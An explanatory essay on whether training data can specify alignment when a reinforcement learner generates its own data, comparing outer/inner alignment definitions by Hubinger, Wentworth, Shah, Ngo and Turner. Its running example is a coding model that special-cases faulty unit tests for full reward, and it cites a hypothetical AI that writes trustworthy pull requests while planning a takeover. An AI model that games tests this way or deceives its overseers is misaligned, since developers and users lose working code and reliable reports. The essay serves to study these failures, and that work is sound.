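# Training data as the specification when a reinforcement learner generates its own data

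## How reinforcement learning differs from learning from a fixed dataset

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by grading what it does. The machine attempts a task, a rule gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Early work applied the method to games, mazes and robots. Since 2022, when OpenAI used it on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it has also become a standard part of training large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding assistants.

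One view of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, treats the training data as the specification. The data define what the developer has asked for, and whatever the model does in new situations is generalization from them. This view suits a model that learns from a finished set of examples better than it suits reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own examples during training and the reward determines which of them training reinforces.

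### Training on a fixed dataset

In supervised learning the developer collects the examples first and trains afterwards. Language models start out this way. In pretraining, the model receives passages from an enormous body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The training algorithm then nudges the model's parameters so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Supervised fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a smaller, curated set of instructions paired with good answers. As Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of the field, fine-tuning maximizes the quantity

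Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), averaged over the pairs (x, y) in the dataset,

where x is the instruction, y the recorded answer and yₜ its t-th token.

The dataset is a constant in this formula: the developer supplies the examples, and the model's performance doesn't change them. The formula also treats every recorded token as something to reproduce, even in a bad example. A model that fits the data well therefore reproduces each kind of behaviour about as often as it occurs there. If one answer in a hundred in the dataset is sloppy, the developer should expect roughly the same proportion of sloppy answers from the model.

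Even so, the examples are only part of the specification. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) point out in *Alignment via Generalization* that a training set-up consists of a loss function (the rule that measures error) and a distribution of data, and that either can be at fault. In their example, every cow in a detector's training and test photographs stands in a grassy field, so the detector may rely on the grass and miss a cow on sand. The loss function is sound, but the photographs don't establish whether the thing to detect is the cow or the field.

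### The on-policy loop

Reinforcement learning uses a grade in place of a recorded answer. Developers use it when they can judge an answer but cannot supply the right one token by token, as with a long proof or a large program. They train a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is itself the policy, where the situation is the prompt plus the text so far and the action is the next token. The grade, called the reward, usually arrives once, at the end of a trajectory, which is one complete attempt. It may come from a second model trained on human preferences, a check against a known answer, or unit tests, which are small programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected one.

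Training then goes round a loop.

1. The developer draws a batch of tasks from a pool, and the current policy writes several attempts at each. Because the policy picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the attempts differ.
2. The reward function scores every attempt.
3. The learning algorithm raises the probability of attempts that did better than par and lowers the probability of those that did worse. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular algorithm for language models, par is the average reward of the attempts at the same task. The algorithm subtracts that average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The rule for turning such numbers into parameter changes is the policy gradient.
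4. After a few such adjustments the developer throws the attempts away, and the altered policy writes the next batch.

Only the fourth step has no counterpart in supervised learning. A model that has become slightly more likely to use some trick will produce more samples containing it, and the next update is computed from those samples.

In a toy example with invented numbers, a coding model has to write a program, and its reward depends on how many unit tests the program passes. Some of the tests have wrong expected outputs, so a correct program fails them. The model can solve the task, which earns 0.8, or give up. It can also special-case the tests by writing code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, including the wrong ones, without doing the task. This earns full marks. The probabilities are those of the starting policy, which is the model as it stands when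 reinforcement learning begins.

| What the model does | Starting probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the task | 0.60 | 0.8 |
| Special-cases the tests | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Gives up | 0.39 | 0 |

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a similar case, in which a program passes every supplied test and performs very well on benchmarks but has a bug on an untested input. They add that optimizing an incomplete criterion can cause such a failure without any intent to deceive.

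If a developer paid programmers for a thousand worked solutions and fine-tuned the model on them, the dataset would contain a special-cased program only if a contributor slipped one in, and a reviewer could find and remove it before training started. In the reinforcement learning loop, the special-cased program enters the training data because the model happened to write it, and it has the highest score in the batch.

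### Learning from other policies' attempts

Training is on-policy when the trajectories come from the current policy and off-policy when they come from anything else, such as a human expert, a stronger model or last week's version of the same model. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) presents a method that uses both kinds of data. It trains on fresh attempts by the current policy, attempts from earlier rounds kept in a replay buffer, and demonstrations that existed before training, which are stored with their rewards and may have unknown authors. An attempt is on-policy in the round that produced it and off-policy in every later round.

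Reusing old attempts saves computing but requires a correction. If the old policy wrote a certain answer twice as often as the current one would, training has to count each stored copy of that answer at half weight. This reweighting (importance sampling) becomes erratic once the two policies differ greatly. Yang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning for language models as overwhelmingly on-policy at present. Part of the reason is that a new attempt takes only one more run of the model, whereas a robot has to act in the physical world.

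The line between on-policy and off-policy training is not sharp. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) classes GRPO and the older, related method PPO (proximal policy optimization) as essentially on-policy, but notes that both can learn from attempts by a slightly older policy if the current policy is still close to it. On-policy training also doesn't seem essential. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), a simple off-policy method matched or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and code generation, though the method's developers ran the comparison themselves.

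*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts supervised fine-tuning as off-policy too, because someone other than the learner wrote the examples. Researchers in classical reinforcement learning use the term more narrowly, but the wider use brings out a practical difference. Outside examples can introduce a model to behaviour that it would almost never produce by itself, while its own attempts give it practice in the situations it actually reaches. In text, those situations depend heavily on the model's earlier choices, because every token it writes becomes part of the prompt for the next.

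The choice between on-policy and off-policy learning can change what an agent learns even when the reward function stays the same. In Cliff Walking, a textbook exercise, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. The shortest route runs along the edge of a cliff, and a fall carries a large penalty. During training, the agent occasionally takes a random step. Q-learning, an off-policy method, estimates the value of a policy that takes no random steps, so it learns the route along the edge. SARSA, an on-policy method, estimates the value of the policy the agent follows in training, including the random steps, so it learns a longer route away from the edge.

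### From objectives to data

Much of the writing on alignment divides the problem in two, along a line that Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) drew in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Outer alignment concerns whether the training objective captures what the designers want, and inner alignment whether the trained model pursues that objective or some other one that happened to do well in training. (Researchers still disagree about how exactly to define the outer half.)

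In the data-as-specification view, the developer supplies data rather than installing an objective in the model. The data shape the machinery inside the model, and that machinery determines what the model does on new inputs. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) set out this chain in detail in *You Are What You Eat*. They argue that most current alignment techniques, from fine-tuning on chosen examples to reinforcement learning from human feedback, work by changing "the effective data distribution" that a model encounters in training. They think the field lacks an understanding of the middle of the chain, the machinery inside the model.

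Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues have good reason to focus on how a network computes its answers. Two networks can do equally well on the training data but work differently inside, and so give different answers on inputs unlike the ones they trained on. Tests that resemble the training data will not distinguish them. They use singular learning theory to explain which of the possible solutions training arrives at. Sumio Watanabe developed this branch of statistics for models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings can fit the data equally well.

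Take two candidate solutions: u, which is simple and slightly wrong, and v, which is complicated and right. After n training examples an idealized Bayesian learner, one that updates probabilities over all possible parameter settings, prefers the solution with the lower value of

n × (average loss on the training examples) + λ × log n,

where λ, the local learning coefficient, measures how complicated a solution is. The loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only with its logarithm, so v wins in the end. Until then u wins, for as long as

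n / log n < (λ of v − λ of u) / (loss of u − loss of v).

Suppose that v, the wanted behaviour, is more complicated than u by 5, and that u's loss is higher by 0.01. The right-hand side is then 500, and the learner sticks with u, the simple wrong answer, until it has seen roughly 4,200 examples. So even if the wanted behaviour fits the dataset better than anything else does, the developer may still get a simplified version of it.

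It is uncertain how far this carries over to real training, because the theorem covers Bayesian inference, while developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which changes one parameter setting in small steps. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues on transformers, the type of network behind language models. In it, gradient descent first approached a simple solution and later converged to a complicated one, much as expected from the formula. However, the simple solution generalized while the complicated one had memorized its training data, so a bias towards simplicity can help the developer as well as hinder them.

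In this version of the view, the specification depends on the number of examples and the learner's preference for simple solutions, as well as on the examples themselves. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who also propose to reduce alignment to generalization, include more in the specification. Theirs is a family of requirements, each consisting of a data distribution, a loss function and a threshold for acceptable loss, and people have to write the last two. For a self-driving car, one requirement might measure how well the car imitates human drivers on ordinary roads and another how often it crashes in a set of hazardous situations. Because each has its own threshold, smoother driving on ordinary roads cannot make up for crashes. The learner trains on some of the requirements, and alignment then depends on whether it also satisfies requirements it did not train on.

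Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues name reinforcement learning as a further challenge because the data distribution shapes the model and the model's actions in turn shape the data distribution. They mention this only briefly, but this two-way influence makes the word "data" ambiguous.

### Three things "the data" can mean

The data might be only the recorded trajectories. For the coding model, these are programs and abandoned attempts. At the start, about one program in a hundred is special-cased, and nothing marks it as different from the rest.

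In reinforcement learning, the training data might be the trajectories that occurred, together with their context and the rewards they received. The stored demonstrations in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* have this form, each with a prompt, a completion and a number. In data like this, for example, a program that special-cases the tests could have a reward of 1.0 and an honest solution a reward of 0.8.

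Or they might be the data-generating process, meaning everything the developer sets: the starting policy, the tasks, the reward function and the learning algorithm. Because sampling is random, two runs with identical settings will yield different scored programs, so the developer fixes only how likely each outcome is.

In supervised learning, the examples carry no scores, and training on a finished dataset proceeds the same way regardless of who compiled it or how. In reinforcement learning, what an agent observes depends on how it acts. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) therefore redefines the dataset in order to extend singular learning theory to reinforcement learning. The new dataset is a list of pairs, each containing a trajectory and the parameters of the policy that produced it. The reward enters separately,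 through the amount by which each trajectory falls short of the best achievable return.

In reinforcement learning, the data-as-specification view depends on whether recorded data, scored data or the data-generating process can serve as the specification. Each has a problem. Recorded data contain no information about what the developer would have preferred. Scored data contain some, but the developer did not choose the trajectories. The developer does choose the data-generating process, but it includes the reward function, which is already the subject of discussions of outer alignment. Treating that process as the specification would therefore leave little difference between this view and the outer alignment view it competes with.

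### Two ways of talking about objectives

The rival language of objectives is also ambiguous, because people use it to describe both reward functions and trained models. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system "is optimized to do" from what it optimizes for. For example, designers optimized the bottle cap to keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself does not pursue any goal. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, draws a similar distinction for reinforcement learners, between the output of the reward function as a measure of success and the states that the learned policy leads the agent to pursue.

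In a maze example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and all the doors in training happen to be red. The reward function also rewards reaching blue doors, although no blue door has ever occurred and no reward for one appears in the scored data. A different reward function, one that rewards reaching anything red, would have produced the same scores throughout training. One can also know the reward function without knowing what the agent pursues. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might head for the doors, competently collect red objects, or simply fail. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, warns against assuming that the agent pursues reward itself.

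The same two kinds of statement apply to the coding model. The first is about its reward function, which ranked special-casing above solving the task before the model had written any code. The second, that a model trained on those rewards is trying to pass tests, is about the model itself, and the table of rewards is not enough to support it.

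## What counts as the specification when the data depend on the learner

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, lead author of the 2019 paper that introduced the terms outer and inner alignment, tried to state exactly when a reward function captures what people want. He called an objective function outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data", is intent aligned. An agent is intent aligned if perfectly pursuing the goal one would infer from its behaviour would lead to no action that people would judge bad or dangerous. Under those training conditions, any remaining fault must lie in the objective. The objective of maximizing paperclips, for example, fails this test however much data the AI gets.

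Hubinger explained in a footnote that by "infinite data" he meant that the model achieves the best possible loss on every data point it ever encounters. This is clear enough for a supervised learner such as a cow detector, because the photographs it is given don't depend on its earlier answers. He conceded that the idea "gets a bit tricky" for reinforcement learning, where the model's actions help determine what it encounters.

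Alex Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) illustrates the problem with the example of a person who likes candy and has sworn off dentists. This person will never collect reward data from a dentist's office, however long they live. One could require the learner to try every action in every situation infinitely often, but Turner doubts that this means anything in the real world, where an agent sees only part of what is going on and often can't go back and try again. The requirement would also leave open how much of the infinite data should come from dentists and how much from candy.

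To fix this, Hubinger asked whether the model follows the optimal policy on the Markov decision process it actually experiences. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. It lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and the reward for each step.

The list includes actions that nobody ever takes, so the optimal policy doesn't depend on which learner explores the process. For the coding model with the faulty unit tests, the optimal policy always special-cases the tests, because that earns the most reward. By Hubinger's definition, the reward function is not outer aligned, whether the starting policy special-cases one program in a hundred or one in a billion. The definition covers the tasks and the reward function but not the starting policy or the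 learning algorithm, so it doesn't depend on the learner. It also leaves out the training data, which are the trajectories that occurred.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, questioned both halves of the footnote. He argued that if the model only has to do well on inputs it actually encounters, memorizing the right answers to that finite set is enough. Hubinger replied that a requirement covering every input the model could encounter would be stronger than he needed and harder to define, because it relies on a counterfactual. A second reader still objected that if memorizers are never intent aligned, no objective can meet the definition, since memorizing always achieves a perfect score.

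Ngo also asked whether the "actual" decision process was that of training or that of deployment, when people use the finished model in a changing world. Hubinger chose deployment. He thought one could handle the changes by describing the situations more abstractly, but he noted that the original reward function might not be well defined over the whole world. At that point, he wrote, "outer alignment starts breaking down as a concept". This can happen quickly with the coding model, because unit tests can score a program but not the model's advice to a customer who wonders whether to commission one at all.

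### Failures in situations that training left out

Hubinger published these definitions in the middle of an argument with John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who thought that people were blaming the trained model for faults in its training. Wentworth started from a formula for the best policy,

π* = the policy π that maximizes E[r₁ + r₂ + … | π],

where the r's are the rewards at successive steps and E is the average over the training distribution. The objective is outer aligned if π* does what people want. Suppose training nevertheless produces a policy that does harm. If it scored as well as π* in training, then the training set-up gave top marks to a harmful policy, and outer alignment has failed. If it scored worse than π*, the optimizer failed to find the best policy. Wentworth concluded that, given outer alignment, every inner alignment failure comes from imperfect optimization.

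His examples came from evolution, which one can think of as training organisms to reproduce. A liking for birth control didn't reduce our ancestors' reproduction, because they had no pills to take, but it does reduce reproduction now. Wentworth counted this as an outer failure, since success in the ancestral environment was a poor proxy for success in the modern one. One reader suggested a starker case, in which every training input has a 0 attached and every input after release has a 1. A model that behaves well only when it sees a 0 would score perfectly in training.

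Ngo objected that this makes almost every failure an outer one, because training environments never match the world exactly and developers can't reproduce every danger in training. He and Hubinger used "outer alignment" for the choice of an objective function alone, whereas Wentworth included the environment. Hubinger added that he had meant the average to cover everything the model would ever encounter. Wentworth accepted that one could separate the two issues by asking first whether the reward function would favour good policies under deployment conditions, and then whether policies that do well in training also do well in deployment.

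The alignment researcher Rohin Shah thought a split along these lines was the useful one. He took outer alignment to mean that the reward function encourages good behaviour on the training distribution, and inner alignment to mean that the learned policy behaves well in deployment. Only good behaviour in deployment matters, so a developer who achieved it with a poor reward function would have lost nothing. Shah recognized a drawback of judging objectives by the training distribution alone. Suppose an agent learns to cross grids that contain no lava, with a reward function that gives 100 points for stepping in lava. Nothing in training reveals the mistake, and an agent that later walks into lava is doing what the reward function favours.

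Wentworth also pointed out that unlimited data wouldn't settle the matter, because the best answer can depend on how often each situation occurs. He gave the example of a system that looks for cancer in MRI scans. Some scans don't contain enough information for a diagnosis, so the same image can come from a healthy patient or a sick one, and the system can do no better than give the more frequent answer. If 60% of the patients with a certain image have cancer in the training hospital and 30% in the hospital that later uses the system, the best answer for that image changes from cancer to healthy. (The percentages are invented.) In on-policy reinforcement learning, even these frequencies are not fixed in advance.

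Wentworth's position resembles the data-as-specification view because he places the fault in what the developer supplied, as with the cows and the grass. But the average in his formula is conditional on π, so it scores each candidate policy on the trajectories that policy would produce, and most candidates never produce any. His "training distribution" is a distribution of tasks, with a reward function that can score any attempt at them. A policy that special-cases the tests scores high in the formula even if no training run ever produces it.

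### Judging only the scores that training gave

Shah later proposed a criterion that needs no imaginary attempts. He introduced it with a *Pop quiz* (2023), which he had put to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. In the quiz, an AI is trained to write pull requests (proposed code changes) and is rewarded when human programmers merge them. The programmers judge every request correctly. After deployment, the AI imprisons people and forces them to merge useless changes all day. Most of the researchers called this outer misalignment. Shah then described a second scenario, in which the AI had realized it was in training and had written useful requests to win trust while already planning its takeover. Almost everyone called that inner misalignment, although the second scenario only adds detail to the first.

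Shah thinks that classifying failures by their objectives can't settle such cases. The designers may have meant to reward a request's usefulness as a programmer judges it, or the probability that a programmer merges it. The two agree throughout training and differ only in the prison, where nobody knows what reward the designers would have given. Shah therefore proposed a test by which a failure is outer if the feedback on the actual training data was bad, and inner if that feedback was good but the program generalized badly from it. By this test, imprisoning the programmers is an inner failure in both versions of the story.

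This is close to treating the scored data as the specification, and it has the same appeal, since anyone with the training records can in principle check the answer. But it still requires a definition of good feedback, which could mean rewarding the right action, or rewarding it only when the model takes it for the right reasons. Under the stricter standard, rewarding a useful pull request that the AI wrote to win trust was bad feedback. Shah himself noted that real training runs contain some mistakes, and that the test sets no threshold for how many pieces of bad feedback make a failure outer.

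On-policy training makes that difficulty worse. In a first batch of a thousand attempts, the coding model special-cases about ten, so about 1% earn a reward they shouldn't. If training then makes special-casing the model's usual method, most of the feedback in later batches is bad. If by luck no special-cased program turns up early on, and the model becomes less likely to write one, there may be hardly any bad feedback. The reward function is the same in both runs, but the amount of bad feedback depends on what the model did. Somebody who sets a threshold of, say, 5% bad feedback would blame the reward function in one run and the model's generalization in the other.

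A commenter pointed out that the test also seems to assume that training ends before anything goes wrong. Shah suggested choosing a moment, counting everything the model has learned from by then as training data, and treating later inputs as test data. For a catastrophe, the moment would be when the AI starts to carry out its plan. This works for a learner that never stops learning, but somebody has to choose the moment.

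Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) looks for a definition based on causes, but begins with a simpler one based on behaviour. If a policy behaves competently but badly in a new environment, the failure is outer if the original reward function gives that behaviour a high reward, and inner, also called goal misgeneralization, if it gives a low one. This works when the new environment resembles the old one. When the two are very different, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward function, so Ngo then asks whether the misbehaviour was caused by incorrect rewards in training or by the learner's inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendency to generalize in one way rather than another. To make this more precise, he suggests measuring how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the misbehaviour. If correcting a few examples would have been enough, the failure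 is clearly outer.

The measure is well defined for a finished dataset. In on-policy training, though, changing one reward changes the attempts that follow, so the size of the correction depends on whether the trajectories are held fixed. Suppose special-casing spreads from ten programs in the first batch to nine hundred in a late one. An auditor who corrects the finished run with its trajectories fixed will have to change many thousands of scores. A developer who repairs the reward function before the run starts has to change ten scores in the first batch and probably fewer in each later one, as the special-cased programs die out. Since Ngo wants to know what would have prevented the misbehaviour, the developer's calculation seems to be the right one, and it requires the whole data-generating process.

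Ngo prefers a framing based on the model's internals. He defines goals as internal representations of outcomes that correlate strongly with the policy's estimates of their value. DeepMind researchers found something similar in an agent playing the video game Quake III, where one neuron became active when an opponent had taken the agent's flag. A policy is then misaligned if its final goals, the things it values for their own sake, correlate poorly with human preferences, and the failure is outer to the extent that different training rewards would have prevented it. Ngo expects prevention to be hard for very capable models, partly because a deceptive policy could earn as much reward in training as an aligned one. Researchers can't yet measure such goals reliably, and he admits that this definition is less precise than his others.

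For models that go on learning after release, Ngo also asks how easily new rewards can change a goal. If a few corrections would have changed it in time, he calls the failure online outer misalignment, because better rewards during deployment would have prevented it. If they wouldn't have, the cause is earlier rewards or the learner's biases. Punishment may only teach the model that people tend to catch a certain kind of misbehaviour. Ngo treats the cases as a spectrum and doesn't say whether the line falls at ten updates or a hundred thousand. Following Paul Christiano, he notes that the answer matters most when a model could cause a catastrophe within a few steps, since even very good feedback would then arrive too late.

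### Reward as a chisel

Turner would prefer not to sort failures this way at all. His essay criticizes a strategy in which developers write a loss or reward function that captures very exactly what people want, train the AI on it, and get the AI to care only about scoring well on it. He argues that such an AI has a reason to look for mistakes in its grader. If the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, the AI cares about the estimate, so it will prefer a plan that fools the grader to one that makes diamonds. The developer then needs a grader that can withstand a very capable opponent, which Turner considers harder than the rest of the alignment problem.

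Turner thinks of reward as a chisel. Each scored attempt changes the network slightly, and the finished network is the result of all those changes. The rewarded behaviour doesn't have to match the behaviour the trainer wants. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it treats just for lifting its front paws off the ground, because those treats lead to standing. Turner also claims that reward is not what a trained agent pursues, and supports this with human examples. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade isn't trying to activate his brain's reward circuitry, even though that circuitry helped to form his loyalty to his friends.

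In a reply to a reader, Turner wrote that what matters is the reward on the data points that actually occurred. To that extent he agrees with those who regard the scored data as fundamental. But the dog example is a problem for calling scored data a specification. The treats helped cause the final behaviour but don't describe it, and someone reading only the trainer's records might conclude that the aim was a dog with slightly raised paws. Data can specify by determining a result or by stating what the developer wants. In imitation learning these two senses nearly coincide, because the examples show the wanted behaviour. In reinforcement learning they can differ widely, and working out the result requires knowing how the learner responds to rewards.

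Turner accepts that nobody can yet predict well how an AI will generalize from its rewards, and he regards this as the central difficulty. He said he would become more pessimistic about his approach if it had produced no experimentally confirmed insights within about a year. One reader agreed that rewards shape a network only indirectly but, unlike Turner, concluded that this gives developers less control over the result and makes alignment harder than it looked. Turner also allows that rewarding the outcome is sensible where the outcome is easy to define, as with a win at chess.

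The original definitions had lost some support by then. Turner quotes Hubinger as admitting that the biggest mistake in the terminology was to presume a particular recipe, in which one finds an aligned loss function and then a model that optimizes it. Hubinger had also privately given Turner a looser definition, in which the developer aims for a model with the goal that the reward function describes. Turner applied it to an agent that earns a reward for reaching a gold coin at the end of each maze. A developer rewarding any metal disk would have given the same rewards, but that ambiguity did no harm if the agent ends up caring about gold coins. In Turner's account of the conversation, which Hubinger endorsed as fair, Hubinger accepts this and adds that in practice one would need more reward data to rule out silver coins.

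Another reader's objection is specific to reinforcement learning, where the grader keeps receiving attempts unlike any it has scored before as the agent learns. If the agent learns to hide a diamond from the evaluation system, for example, the system may not reward the agent for being near it. Turner disagreed that a more robust reward function is the natural remedy. Still, how a grader would score attempts that haven't happened yet can affect training once they do happen.

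### Rewards that training never gave

One case captures the whole dispute. Suppose the coding model never special-cases tests during training, where it always scores higher for solving the task than for giving up. After release, it special-cases a customer's faulty tests, perhaps because its pretraining data described the trick.

| Criterion | Type of failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's 2020 definition | Outer | The optimal policy special-cases faulty tests |
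| Wentworth's argument | Outer | Special-casing would have scored highest in training |
| Ngo, by behaviour | Outer | The original reward function gives full marks to what the model did |
| Ngo, by cause | Probably inner | Training contains no reward for special-casing to correct |
| Shah, by feedback | Inner | The scores in training favoured the right behaviour |

The label depends on whether one counts the 1.0 that special-casing would have earned. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment*, a later essay, recommends deciding explicitly which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the training process. A developer might, for instance, rely on the training process to teach a model not to kidnap people. Such a decision would settle the disagreement about labels, but not whether a reward the model never received affects it.

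If a behaviour never occurred in training, we can often still find out what reward it would have received, by running the reward function or asking the human raters. A commenter on Shah's post argued that this reward had no influence on the finished model, so it is silly to classify the model's failures by it. Shah took this as another good reason to doubt definitions based on objectives.

As a claim about a finished model, this is correct, and one can prove it for the ordinary training loop. Write θₖ for the model's parameters in round k, τ₁ … τₙ for the attempts it makes in that round, R for the reward function and U for the learning algorithm's update. Then

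θₖ₊₁ = U(θₖ, τ₁ … τₙ, R(τ₁) … R(τₙ)).

The reward function R affects training only through the scores of attempts that occurred. Suppose two runs start from the same parameters with the same random draws, and their reward functions differ only in how they score special-cased programs. The first batch of attempts is the same in both. If it contains no special-cased program, the scores and the update are also the same, and so is the second batch. If special-casing never occurs, this continues through training and the two runs produce identical models.

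The proof assumes that the model has the same information about both reward functions. If the prompt describes the grading, or the model can open the file of tests, changing the reward function can change what the model reads and so what it does. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, raises the more exotic possibility that a model might respond to distant incentives if it reasons about its rewards and tries to earn them. For example, someone might promise to reinforce its present actions much later, and the model's expectation of that reward would influence its behaviour before anyone gave it. How far any model would respond this way is an open question, and the simple argument does not require such a model.

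Suppose the same two reward functions are compared partway through a run of 200 rounds, each with 1,000 attempts, and the starting policy special-cases one program in 100,000. Function A gives a special-cased program 1.0, and function B gives it 0. The first round has about a 99% chance of containing no special-cased program. If the probability of special-casing stays the same until the first one appears, about 61% of runs still have none after 50 rounds. In those runs, the scored data so far and the current model are exactly the same under A and B.

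A and B are likely to diverge over the full 200 rounds, because there is about an 86% chance that at least one special-cased program turns up, and when it does, A raises its probability while B lowers it further. Under GRPO, the first increase can be large. If a group of eight attempts contains seven honest solutions scored 0.8 and one special-cased program scored 1.0, the special-cased program gets an adjusted score of about +2.6 and each honest solution gets about −0.4. The update therefore favours the special-cased program over the honest solutions, and the next batch is sampled from the updated policy.

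The reward for a behaviour that hasn't occurred can help predict which data come next, even though it isn't in the data. In supervised learning, a label that nobody wrote gives no such help, because the next example is already in the dataset. In on-policy training, someone who knows the current model and all the scored data so far, but not the reward function, lacks information that could help predict the rest of the run. A developer choosing between reward functions A and B before training begins has no scored data and has to compare rewards that neither function has yet given.

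The prediction depends on the policy as well as the reward. If the starting policy would special-case one program in a trillion, the same 200,000 attempts will almost certainly contain none, and A and B will lead to the same model in practice. Hubinger's optimal policy still special-cases, because a decision process contains every possible action, however unlikely the learner is to try it. His definition describes where training might lead with unlimited exploration, so it can be a poor guide to a particular run. Scored data determine what the finished run did to the model, but they can't distinguish A from B until the behaviour occurs.

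About 14% of the runs in this example end without a special-cased program, and in those runs A and B leave the developer with the same model. This settles the matter only while the parameters stay frozen. If the developer resumes training a month later, or lets the model keep learning from customers, the unused reward becomes relevant again.

The prediction doesn't require the model to want the reward, and in the example the model may not know that a grader exists. The prediction follows from the learning algorithm, which strengthens any behavior that scores well once the model happens to produce it. The reward function that matters here is the one that runs, including its faulty tests, even if the developer meant to write a different one.

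The argument also doesn't justify every appeal to rewards that nobody gave. A developer can run a special-cased program through the tests today and see its score, because the program is an attempt at one of the training tasks. But Shah doubted that there is a definite score that imprisoned programmers would give to a useless pull request. An ordinary training run would also never reach the prison scenario, so nobody needs that score to predict which data will come next.

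## Theory: reinforcement learning rewritten as supervised learning on weighted data

The strongest support for the data-as-specification view comes from the mathematics of a single training update. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates a policy as supervised fine-tuning on the same attempts would, except that it weights each attempt by its reward. The proof takes a few lines, and several research groups have extended the idea from one update to a whole training run.

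### A single update

Let P(τ) be the probability that the current policy, with parameters θ, produces the trajectory τ, and let R(τ) be its reward. The expected reward is

J = Σ P(τ) R(τ),

where the sum covers all possible trajectories. To raise J, the algorithm needs the gradient ∇J, the direction in which a small change to the parameters increases J fastest. Changing the parameters alters P but not R, so

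∇J = Σ ∇P(τ) R(τ).

Nobody can add up a term for every possible program. However, the gradient of log P(τ) is ∇P(τ) / P(τ), so one can replace ∇P(τ) with P(τ) ∇log P(τ), which gives

∇J = Σ P(τ) R(τ) ∇log P(τ).

This is an average over the policy's own attempts, and a sample is enough to estimate it. With n attempts,

∇J ≈ (1/n) Σ R(τᵢ) ∇log P(τᵢ).

For a language model, log P(τ) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, which supervised fine-tuning also maximizes. In a game or a robotics task, P also includes the probabilities of events in the environment, but these don't depend on θ and drop out of the gradient. Fine-tuning on the same n attempts uses the same formula without the factor R(τᵢ). If every reward is 1 or 0, the update is a fine-tuning step on only the correct attempts.

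Suppose the coding model's first batch of 1,000 attempts contains 600 honest solutions with a weight of 0.8 each, 10 special-cased programs with a weight of 1.0 each, and 390 abandoned attempts with a weight of 0. An engineer who received the attempts and their weights, but knew nothing about the unit tests, could carry out the update with ordinary supervised training code.

Most algorithms first subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from every reward. The average in this batch is 0.49, so the weights become +0.31 for a solution, +0.51 for a special-cased program and −0.49 for an abandoned attempt. Subtracting a constant b leaves the gradient unchanged on average. The term it removes, b Σ P(τ) ∇log P(τ), equals b Σ ∇P(τ), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1.

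The same fact makes some on-policy methods equivalent to plain imitation. SPIN trains a model on pairs of answers, with a human demonstration as the better answer and the model's own attempt as the worse one. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a simple variant of SPIN makes the same updates on average as supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations, because the term containing the model's own attempts averages to zero.

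### Treating the data as something to optimize

A training run consists of many updates, each on a new batch. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020), in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, describe the whole run by letting the algorithm choose the data as well as the policy. Let q be any distribution over trajectories, which will serve as the training data. If rewards are positive, then

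log J = log Σ q(τ) × P(τ) R(τ) / q(τ) ≥ Σ q(τ) [log R(τ) + log P(τ) − log q(τ)].

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side, denoted F, is a lower bound on the logarithm of the expected reward, and an algorithm can raise F by improving the policy and the data in turn.

With q fixed, F depends on the policy only through the average of log P(τ) over the data. Maximizing this average is supervised learning on q, usually called behaviour cloning.

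With the policy fixed, the algorithm looks for the q that maximizes

(average of log R(τ) under q) − KL(q‖P).

The KL divergence KL(q‖P) is the average of log(q(τ)/P(τ)) over trajectories drawn from q. It is zero when q and P are the same and grows as q favours trajectories that P makes unlikely. The best data therefore have high rewards and stay close to what the policy already produces. The q that maximizes F is proportional to P(τ) × R(τ). For that q, F equals log J, so an exact supervised step that raises F also raises the expected reward.

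In the coding example, the products are 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for honest solutions, 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.01 for special-cased programs and 0 for abandoned attempts. The optimized data are therefore 98% honest solutions and 2% special-cased programs, and a policy that fits them will special-case 2% of the time, twice as often as before.

Eysenbach and colleagues show that several older algorithms implicitly carry out these two steps. Reward-weighted regression imitates recorded attempts in proportion to their rewards. Self-imitation learning ranks the attempts and copies those at the top. A simpler method is to collect experience with a noisy version of the policy and keep the best 10%. Without the noise, this method keeps 100 programs from the coding model's first batch, 10 of them special-cased. The same attempts and scores thus yield a training set with 2% special-casing under one rule and 10% under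 another.

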